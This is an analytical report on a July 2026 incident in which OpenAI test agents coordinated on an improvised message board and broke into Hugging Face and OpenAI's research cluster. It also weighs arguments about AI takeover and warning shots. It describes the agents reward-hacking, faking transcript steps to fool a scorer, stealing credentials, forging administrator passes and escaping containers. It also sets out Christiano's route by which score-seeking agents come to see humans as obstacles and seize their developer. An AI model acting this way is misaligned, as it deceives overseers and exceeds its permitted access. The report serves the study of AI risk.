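# Rapid AI progress and whether another warning shot will come before an AI takeover

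## The claim of August 2026 and the terms it uses

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the break-in, published a post about it on 28 August, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", that she expected "extremely rapid advances in capabilities" over the next six months, and that she was not sure another warning would come "before it's too late".

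An AI takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that people notice, take as evidence of the danger of a takeover, and still have time to act on. Cotra called the attack a warning shot. OpenAI used the same phrase in its own public account of the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

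Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), where she studies how people could lose control of advanced AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how METR tests what these models can do without a person carrying out each step. Before joining METR, she ran the technical AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, according to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Ajeya Cotra*. She came third among more than 400 entrants in a 2025 survey of predictions about AI, according to the host of Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

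Cotra (2022) had already argued in *AI Takeover* that takeover was the most likely outcome if AI companies raced ahead with the training methods of the day and nobody made specific efforts to prevent it. A reader may want to discount her alarm a little because she already held this view. But the July attack surprised even her, and in the post she describes five things she had badly wrong before she saw the evidence, including how many agents took part and what they were trying to achieve.

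Two days before the post, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published that evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July and relies on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Cotra wrote at the top of the post that the opinions were her own and did not represent her employer or her fellow investigators, so the 50% judgement is not a METR finding.

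### The terms

An agent is an AI model that plans and uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In OpenAI's July test, each agent received software with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data.

A swarm is many agents that run at once and coordinate. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

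Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model that is supposed to repair a program might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. The usual explanation is that the program that checks a model's work in training looks only at the final answer, so cheating that reaches that answer gets the same reinforcement as honest work, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* puts it. The July attack grew out of reward hacking. Most of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

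Loss of control is broader than takeover. It means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. If copies of a model spread across rented servers faster than engineers could find and delete them, that would be loss of control even if the copies only solved puzzles.

Takeover is the extreme case, which Cotra described in 2022 as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. In the version she now has in mind, agents secretly come to run an AI company, wait until armies depend on its models, and then use that dependence to seize power.

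The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a takeover, whether or not they know it. In the example above, it might be the day the agents gained control of the company's monitoring systems, perhaps a year before any general noticed something wrong. "Too late" in Cotra's sentence has to mean after this moment. A warning that arrives then is useless, however clear, so the time for useful warnings ends before the takeover itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also uses the phrase in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

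Cotra's post also depends on the term "rogue deployment", which means a group of agents that runs on an AI company's own computers without the staff having started it or knowing about it. For example, an agent would create a rogue deployment if it got hold of an employee's login and launched a hundred copies of itself with the monitoring switched off.

### How firmly Cotra holds each part

Cotra's figure of 50% is a distance between two points, not a probability. The starting point is the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited test cases or opened answer files. The end point is a full takeover, reached through a takeover of the AI company. The distance reflects the scale of the misbehaviour, the cooperation between agents, the ambition and time span of their aims, and their deceptiveness. These describe what agents are inclined to do rather than what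 they are able to do. Nobody has a unit for any of them, and Cotra based the number on what the distance "feels like".

People who repeat the claim tend to leave out its starting point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, quoted the 50% judgement three days later in his newsletter (*Import AI 471*) but omitted the comparison with the earlier reward hacks, so his readers could not tell what the 50% was measured from.

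Cotra's only dated forecast is that frontier agents will "likely" be capable of establishing a covert rogue deployment in six months. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she called this "quite likely to be possible within six months" if the companies do not dramatically improve their security. She added that it might already be possible, and that she lacked the expertise and the visibility into the companies to know. She also writes in her post that another jump like that of the past six months would be enough to make agents try very hard to maintain such a deployment. She does not say that a second jump of the same size would cover the rest of the distance by February, even if the first covered more than half.

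She is less confident about what would happen after that. She finds it "plausible" that a rogue deployment could grow into a takeover. In that scenario, the hidden agents would draw each new model into the swarm and tamper with security, the company would hand over more of its work to those models, and governments and militaries would come to depend on them. She gives no dates for these steps. In the interview she allowed for a wide range of dates when recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems, which then do the same) might take off. She argued that the timing matters less than one would think, because a hidden deployment could wait.

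She is even less definite about further warnings. She is "not sure" that one will come, but she doesn't predict that none will. In the original post, she was unsure of "another warning shot". On 30 August she expanded the passage in response to questions and changed this to "such a clear warning shot", which is less dramatic and easier to defend. The new wording fits what she said in the interview, where she expected that "much more concerning things will probably happen" but that they might never again be so easy to see. The post's subtitle, which says this "might be the last one we get", still supports the stronger reading.

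Readers had some reason to be confused. On the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, a commenter listed seven routes to a takeover, from nanotechnology to a sudden robot coup, and observed that most of them would not be available within six months. That is a fair objection to a forecast of takeover by February, but not to a forecast that agents will be able to hide inside an AI company by then. A later commenter, writing after the edit, understood her to be making the second forecast.

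By November she sounded more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", though she hedges the claim with "naively". Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at almost everything. The same article reports that even most people who fear a takeover think risks this extreme are more likely a few years away than a few months.

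### The argument in steps

Cotra wrote a blog post and not a proof, but her reasoning goes into four lines:

1. The July attack was a large part of the way to an AI takeover.
2. Six months of progress could cover much of the rest.
3. In that time no further incident need occur. If one does, people may fail to notice it, or notice it and fail to act.
4. So the July attack may have been the last useful warning.

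She doubts that a clear warning will come again because future swarms could cover their tracks better and AI companies could paper over the problem. Both reasons concern whether people would notice an incident. This report adds a case she doesn't mention, in which everyone sees an incident and carries on as before. It belongs in the argument because a warning that nobody acts on is no more useful than one that goes unnoticed.

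The conclusion is easy to reach because of the word "may". Refuting it outright would require showing that another useful warning is almost certain to come. Anyone who wants to base a decision on it would need to show that the chance of no further warning is large. Cotra gives no figure for that chance, and most of the disagreement is about how large it is.

The main evidence against the idea that the attack was a large part of the way would be that the agents' conduct depended on circumstances OpenAI can simply remove. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra said that the impossible tasks had much more clearly contributed to what happened than the test's hacking theme had. Rerunning the test with other tasks would show whether she is right, but OpenAI has shut away the main model involved and lets nobody evaluate it, which she thinks is a mistake. Another experiment would be to tell similar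 agents that people, not a scoring program, will read their logs. Cotra guesses that they would plot against the people as elaborately as the July agents plotted against the scorer. If they mostly behaved, or deceived people clumsily, the 50% would look much too high.

The part of the road that remains could also turn out to be the hard part. According to the summary of his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano holds that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that it mainly lacked two things: agents that saw humans as obstacles, and the ambition to take over fully. Those are large things to lack. (Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he and Cotra are married, as Mother Jones mentions, so their two alarms are not quite two independent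 readings.)

Slow progress in capabilities between August and February would be the plainest evidence against the six-month forecast. A supervised test in which a company's best agents tried and failed to establish a rogue deployment on its own systems would also count against it. Cotra made her forecast conditional on security staying roughly as it is, so the companies can make it false by improving their security. The evidence since August on the speed of progress supports her forecast. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data behind that conclusion.

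A single good counterexample would be enough to disprove the doubt about further warnings. If a second serious incident comes to light before March, and companies and officials treat it as evidence about takeover and change course while they still can, then the warning in July was not the last useful one, whether or not the 50% is right. Months without a reported incident would settle much less, because outsiders would see no incidents whether no agents had misbehaved or some had hidden it well.

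Reliable monitoring would help to tell those cases apart. According to MINT Research, OpenAI says that if its monitors of the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts) had been running, they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is evidence against the fear that nobody would notice, as long as agents keep writing down what they are doing.

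The conclusion also assumes that the July incident was useful as a warning. OpenAI responded by announcing changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called the least the company could do. If those changes achieve little, then people noticed the warning but failed to use it, and it matters less whether another one comes.

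### The six months

Six months from the post run from 28 August 2026 to 28 February 2027, with the halfway mark at 28 November. Only the forecast about rogue deployments falls due at the end of that period. Even then it will be hard to score, because it is about what agents are able to do. They might be able to set up a hidden deployment but never try, or they might set one up and the people scoring the forecast would probably not find out in time.

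Outsiders also get access to the most advanced models late. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the Dwarkesh Podcast, described Fable as the best model available to the public at the time and said Anthropic had been using it internally since February. He estimated that the public was about six months behind. If that lag holds, the models outsiders can examine in late February 2027 will be roughly the ones the companies had when Cotra wrote her post.

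## The attack on Hugging Face and how far it was from a takeover

OpenAI tested how well its newest models could hack on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, since the filters would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct access to the internet. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, which they fetched from a shared internal store. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies that store as the agents' main way out to the internet.

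Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw that the agent had to exploit could not be turned into a working attack, and it is hard to tell in advance which flaws can be. ExploitGym's designers think that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs have this problem. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

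### From a plea for help to a break-in

OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its flaw was useless because the program threw away the output of the faulty code. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Other agents replied with folder names of their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July there were over 70,000 messages and files. Agents had been leaving notes in the store since May, during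 part of the research model's training, and OpenAI had wiped the store only on 6 July, after their traffic crashed it.

According to Wijk and colleagues' summary, the agents had a cheat that worked for every task within four hours. They could calculate the hidden string that each task asks for without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned them a perfect score. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automatic judge would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. OpenAI had installed no such judge, but the agents spent most of their work over the following days, including the break-in, trying to deceive it.

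On 9 July, a newer agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget took over as organiser. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier versions, while others tried to falsify transcripts or tamper with the scorer. Some experiments needed volunteers, and agents near the end of their budgets agreed to run them even though doing so could ruin their own tasks and they could gain nothing from the results. One such experiment was to plant a script that would send back information about the scorer after the agent had shut down.

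The agents' discipline was uneven. They invented personal mailboxes, holds and vetoes, and adopted cryptographic signatures after one accidentally impersonated another. But one agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped it held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. By the afternoon they could run their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several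 clusters (groups of servers that operate as one system). They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task but took part because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the uploads malicious. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands in the test. OpenAI found that agents with hard tasks and long budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

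The attack faded before anyone stopped it. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents shut down at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven leading coordinators were gone. The investigators don't know why but suspect that some outside process killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were.

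### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the outside investigators think they were looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's numbers support the investigators' account. Nearly all the tasks in question had never been solved by any model, and the agents could already calculate the string, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. The agents did download private test files, but that fits either explanation.

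The difference matters for any comparison with a takeover. An agent that steals answers is finished once it has them, but one that studies its examiner to deceive it is working against oversight, and it can always find another check that might catch it.

OpenAI and the investigators also disagree about whether the agents' tampering affected the records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked steps, because OpenAI itself supplied the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators may have missed better ones. In the cases they saw, whenever agents gave a reason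 for tampering, it was to trick the automatic scorer, not people. The agents didn't try to disguise their chain of thought, which would have revealed the tampering to anyone who read it.

### What three people could learn in six days

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't receive a set covering nearly all the agents on the main board until the last visit. They estimate it holds a bit over 90% of what agents did there during the week. Agents also communicated in other places, including datasets on Hugging Face, and some transcripts break off early.

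Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for anyone to read in full in the time available, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the copies overlooking large amounts of data, inventing differences between datasets and adopting the point of view of the agents they were supposed to examine. The investigators cannot rule out that the copies lied. They also worry that the summaries may have erred in both directions, making the agents' deception look more innocent than it was and their teamwork more impressive.

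OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation, so the investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also could not test the main model on a different task, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible, even though Cotra's 50% judgement depends heavily on what such agents would do in other circumstances.

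### The break-in at OpenAI itself

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, in a separate episode that continued until 19 July. This is the part of the story that most resembles the first stage of Cotra's scenario, but she and her colleagues did not investigate it because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. The public account therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

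According to that account, agents took over the software store on 13 July and stole the key it used to sign administrator passes, which let them issue passes to themselves. Six days later, in a different test run, agents from another internal model found the key material and forging code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to gain administrator access. Agents also used a recently published flaw to escape from their container (a walled-off section of a machine) and take control of the machine it ran on. From there they spread through the connected systems.

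By the afternoon of 19 July, agents had administrator control of the cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to switch the monitoring off. The agents also opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Inside the test environment, they took over the access points that other agents used to reach a task.

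The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in the following hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, described agents that gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems and began to award themselves high scores. OpenAI's timeline does not include the agents awarding themselves scores. Its final entry for the agents on 19 July records that they used a working exploit to capture one task's hidden string, as the test had asked. Staff started shutting the runs down three minutes later. No one knows what the agents would have done with a few more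 days in the cluster.

### What a takeover needs

One way to test "more than 50% of the way" is to list what a takeover would require and compare the list with July.

| A takeover needs | In July the agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to seize control | Lacked it | They wanted passing scores on a test. |
| Coordination | Showed it | About 1,200 agents shared tools, divided up work and took risks for one another. |
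| Breaking into systems | Showed it | They became administrators at Hugging Face and in part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. |
| Control of the developer | Showed it in part | They controlled one research cluster until staff intervened. OpenAI's products kept running as usual. |
| Secrecy | Showed it in part | They faked some records to fool a scorer but wrote out their plans in their chain of thought. |
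| Survival after discovery | Lacked it | Staff at both companies cut them off, although later agents reused keys that earlier ones had left behind. |
| Power over people and physical resources | Lacked it | They directed other agents and used servers that belonged to someone else. |

Some of these entries are debatable. The agents went unnoticed for days, but this is weak evidence of stealth because OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

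Some of the agents' methods outlasted the individual agents, which is arguably a form of survival. OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July, and agents had a new message board running two days later. After 13 July, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures that the first wave had developed.

Any score based on the table would depend on how the list is divided. With one point for each thing that the agents showed and half a point for each that they showed in part, they get three points out of seven, or 43%. But "breaking into systems" could just as well be three entries: finding flaws, stealing credentials and spreading through a network. The agents did all three, so their score would rise to five out of nine, or 56%, even though the facts are the same.

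A better list wouldn't tell us the probability of a takeover either. Someone who owns a ladder, a crowbar and a van has most of what a burglary needs, but the chance that they will commit one may still be close to zero. A takeover needs nearly everything on the list at once, so the missing entries matter more than the number of completed ones.

The percentage also can't be used to estimate how much time is left, because the table's entries may fill up at very different speeds. A change in training might, within weeks, give agents a motive to seize control. Power over armies or factories might take them years to acquire, or people might hand it over in the ordinary course of business. The entries also depend on one another. Agents that wanted control would have a reason to hide and to make themselves hard to remove, so a single change in what they want could affect three rows of the table.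 This is the best argument that the remaining distance could be short even though the missing pieces are large.

### Cotra's reasons

Cotra compared agents' behaviour in July with the single-agent reward hacks of six months earlier, rather than using a list like this. The change was large, with agents now handing projects on to successors and sacrificing their own scores for the group.

Even here, the result depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that a takeover needed a million cooperating agents. Going from one agent to 1,200 covers about 0.1% of the distance if each agent counts equally, and about half of it if each tenfold increase counts equally. Neither scale is wrong, but tenfold steps seem more natural for software that anyone with enough computers can copy. People who measure in tenfold steps will find Cotra's judgement more reasonable than people who count each agent equally will.

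Her strongest reason concerns deception. She thinks the July agents were hardly trying to be sneaky and could easily have hidden from people if they had wanted to. The techniques they developed against the automated scorer would also have corrupted the transcripts that a human investigator reads. On this view, they had most of the skill needed to deceive people.

"Easily" goes beyond the evidence. The agents' faked commands worked only in small tests, and setting up a fake left visible traces in the transcript. Many of the agents wanted to erase their earlier cheating from the record, but none managed to. They also misjudged their opponent, since the judge they feared didn't exist. The July agents had no practice against human investigators, who can change their methods, compare records from different companies and unplug machines.

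The 50% judgement is therefore reasonable as a description of how far agents' behaviour had moved since the reward hacks of early 2026, but too high as an estimate of how much of a takeover the agents had accomplished. They had acquired almost no lasting power, and nothing in the transcripts suggests they wanted any.

### Christiano's route from a high score to a takeover

Christiano's comparison depends less on numbers. He and Wiblin list two escalations that were missing in July, seeing humans as obstacles and wanting to take over fully. Both belong in the first row of the table because they concern what the agents were trying to do. In his lectures, Christiano largely tried to explain how agents that only want high scores might come to think this way.

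The route starts with reward hacking in training. OpenAI reports that, while training the models involved in the attack, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the stored original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July model.

Developers then penalise the cheating they catch. According to Christiano and Wiblin, some models respond by cheating more cleverly, and whatever could catch them then becomes a problem for them. In July the agents thought a scoring program would catch them, but stronger agents on broader tasks might correctly conclude that people would. El Diario de Sonora reports Christiano's view that the agents would then come to see humans as the greatest obstacle and look for ways to reduce the risk of interference. They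 would prefer that people were distracted, that fewer people were watching, or that agents had already hacked whatever people relied on for information.

The safest way to protect a score is to control the process that produces it. That process runs on the developer's computers, so the agents take over the developer. In the version El Diario de Sonora reports, they then spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. Each gain makes the next easier, until people no longer decide anything important. The agents' tools would include hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gives a similar list from the second lecture.

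The evidence is weaker for the later steps toward a takeover. Researchers have documented in detail how agents cheat and learn to cheat, and have seen them conceal it from a scoring program. The seizure of the test cluster on 19 July looks like an early form of taking over the developer, although the agents held only part of one company's research systems, and only until the staff responded. Only arguments support the steps after that. No agent in the July records tried to recruit a human ally or acquire a company.

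Christiano's standard for a takeover is also very demanding. He said that at that point even a US president trying to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US army, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A handful of ordinary engineering measures was enough to stop the July attack.

In October, Christiano described the harms from July and similar incidents as very small in scale, but said they might become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). In the lectures, he asked what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028. He argues that AI systems already fail in this way and will become capable enough for the failure to matter much more.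 His argument therefore depends less on the 50% judgement than it first appears, and more on how fast capabilities grow.

Many people disagree with him about the last row of the table, since software in a data centre cannot physically act on the world by itself. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, physical power comes late, as a result of other advantages, and we can infer little from its absence in July. If robots, factories and soldiers are hard to win over through persuasion and hacking, physical power is a long way off. The July attack provides no evidence of how hard this would be, because the agents never had a reason to try.

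### Objections

Some researchers who study AI progress were less surprised by the break-in than Cotra was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, said it had already expected such capability based on cyber benchmarks. If so, the July break-in continued a known trend and gives less reason to think that the world had suddenly moved closer to a takeover.

That is a good correction for anyone who was shocked that AI models could hack a well-defended company. It has less force against Cotra, who compares what agents do with their hacking skill rather than the skill itself. Benchmarks that score agents one at a time are also weak evidence of what hundreds of them can do together, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. Nor is the predictability of the hacking very reassuring,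 since benchmarks that correctly predicted this much presumably predict more to come.

Others point to the agents' apparent lack of ill will. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do, and doing so rather cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Investigators had not yet read the agents' reasoning, and it later emerged that the agents knew they were doing something unethical. They still seem to have had no wish to harm Hugging Face, but agents wouldn't need such a wish to take over by the route Christiano describes. In his scenario, agents push people aside to protect a score, much as the July agents bypassed Hugging Face's security to learn about one.

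In its defence, OpenAI says the circumstances were an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers that drew agents away from their work. It also reran the test with the instructions and software its paying customers get. In these preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that the conduct in July depended on the setting, but it comes only from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. It is also less relevant to Cotra's scenario, which begins inside an AI company, where researchers test new models without the protections that customers get, as OpenAI did in July. The factors behind the July conduct will not stay unusual for long either. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex work, trains its models to collaborate,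 and concedes that it cannot guarantee every training task has a proper solution.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, raises the most useful doubts. In a commentary on the interview with Patel, he accepts the basic argument that the best strategy for a sufficiently hard task is to take over the grading, and that if this would provoke resistance, compromising the whole company may be worthwhile. But he lists several ways the escalation could end much better.

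An AI system might stop seeking further control once it gets its reward. The agents' behavior in July gives some reason to doubt this, since they had a string that would have earned full marks within hours and kept going because they weren't sure it would count. An agent that worries about losing its score later has a reason to keep adding protection. Still, those agents had not yet received any reward, so nobody saw what they would do with a secure one.

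The system might also hold back because it judged the consequences or the risks too great. One agent did refuse to take part in July, but hundreds of others joined, so a single refusal may matter little. A stronger argument is that agents would hold back to avoid being caught. That would prevent an open attack for a while, but it would also favour agents that wait and hide.

Two of Mowshowitz's possibilities involve a change in the system's goals. It might come to value reward in a broader sense than a test score. Or it might become a gradient hacker, a model that steers its own development through its behavior in training, and use the rewards it has captured to change itself, perhaps for the better. Whether either would be good for people depends on the goals the system ends up with, and the July transcripts contain little evidence about those.

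Finally, people might notice the problem before it became irreversible or too expensive to fix. Mowshowitz suspects that many readers reject Christiano's claim at this point because they do not believe that a company could fail to recover from such an incident. What happened in July supports these readers. OpenAI removed the software store from its research environment, began rebuilding the cluster, locked away the model and stayed in business. But it was giving up only a test and a research prototype. Christiano worries about a company that might not survive shutting down the agents doing most of its work, perhaps while a competitor kept its own running.

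## What counts as a warning shot

Nobody can say whether another warning shot has come since August without first settling what would count as one. People have used the term for a rude chatbot and for a disaster that kills thousands. The definition given at the start breaks down into four conditions:

1. An AI system does something serious that its developers did not want.
2. People find out.
3. They take it as evidence that AI systems could take over.
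4. They still have time to act.

An investigator can check the first two against logs and dates. The third is about what people conclude from an incident, so two readers can agree on every detail and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot. Nobody can check the fourth at the time, because the point of no return may pass unnoticed.

The third condition also depends on who "they" are. Researchers who already expect a takeover will see evidence for it in almost any incident, so we learn little from their alarm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis that favours an immediate halt to building more capable AI, similarly argues that an event changes the minds only of people who had not fully predicted it. The analysis also adds requirements beyond the four conditions: the event should be sudden and vivid, it should turn people against further AI development instead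 of making them want more AI for defence, and someone should have a policy ready. These requirements concern whether a warning succeeds, so an event can fail them and still be a warning shot.

### Signs, near misses, misuse and false alarms

A warning sign is evidence of danger without a serious incident, such as a worrying test result. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds. One kind, Anthropic's Siren, fits this definition. It is a controlled study in which researchers put bait in front of models. Miner traces the failures in the other three kinds to weak infrastructure.

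A near miss is an event that almost became a catastrophe, even if nobody heard about it, while an event can be a warning shot only to people who hear about it. The forum post *rhollerith dot com's shortform* proposes the term "near miss" for an AI disaster that kills many people but leaves survivors. It argues that a real warning shot comes from someone who could have hit you but would rather keep you alive. A commenter replied that the shooter needn't care about you, since a warning is easier than a fight. On either view, the July agents did not fire a warning shot, because they weren't trying to tell anyone anything.

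Misuse also fails the first condition, because a person wanted the harm. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) collects several cases that drew far less attention than the July attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The Mexican breach did far more damage than the July attack, but it is weaker evidence about takeover, because it shows how well AI can hack and very little about what AI does without being asked.

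One part of the Mexican case is harder to classify, because Claude picked out a target on its own but was helping people who wanted to do damage. The security company Dragos found that during a break-in at a water utility, Claude identified the systems that run the physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had shown no prior interest in them.

People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for a warning shot. After outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

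### Gao's question

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, wrote a strict definition of a warning shot for his question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. To count, a single event had to directly cause several major AI organisations to change direction sharply at the same time and put much more effort into alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend). Several smaller events that slowly changed attitudes would not count, nor would a change at only one company.

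At least two of the organisations had to come from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, a Chinese research institute. Elsewhere in the text the threshold is "more than 2", so it is unclear whether two would be enough. A company could show its change of direction by publicly calling the event a warning shot and announcing new priorities, or by suddenly shifting its research.

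While betting was open, the market probability of this was 16 to 18%. One participant asked whether OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might qualify. Gao said it didn't, in spirit or in letter, because it continued a gradual trend, had no single trigger and had not influenced any other lab.

The copies of the question in circulation include no ruling, so this section applies the criteria to the events directly. Only the July attack is a serious candidate. OpenAI did roughly what Gao described when it called the attack a warning shot and announced changes. A second organisation that did so is harder to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September for slowing down, but Anthropic isn't on the list. Google joined more than 100 companies in a pledge on 27 August, but the pledge was far from a sharp turn towards alignment. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for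 AI* describes it as a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks with no binding commitments.

The answer should be No under the criteria as written. To argue for Yes, one would have to treat all the autumn's pledges as the effect of one event. Gao reserved the right to decide ambiguous cases by the spirit of the question, but his ruling on GPT-4 suggests he would not accept that argument.

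### Half of all policymakers

In 2024, a contributor to an AI safety forum proposed a different test. A warning shot is convincing if it comes before the point of no return and more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development afterwards. This test is even harder to pass than Gao's, which was based on what companies do.

One researcher told the same contributor that only an AI seizing control of a data centre would change their mind. The contributor thought that would probably be too late. Something close to this happened on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster and staff began shutting them down the same day. There was still time to respond, but the incident did not persuade half of all policymakers.

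Others in that discussion suggested that catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company would count. Nobody has shown that this happened in July. In Metaculus' *Will Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed to have taken OpenAI weights* (2026), 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation before 2027 at 7%. That is a small group, and the weights could have been taken without anyone confirming it.

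### Gwern's objection

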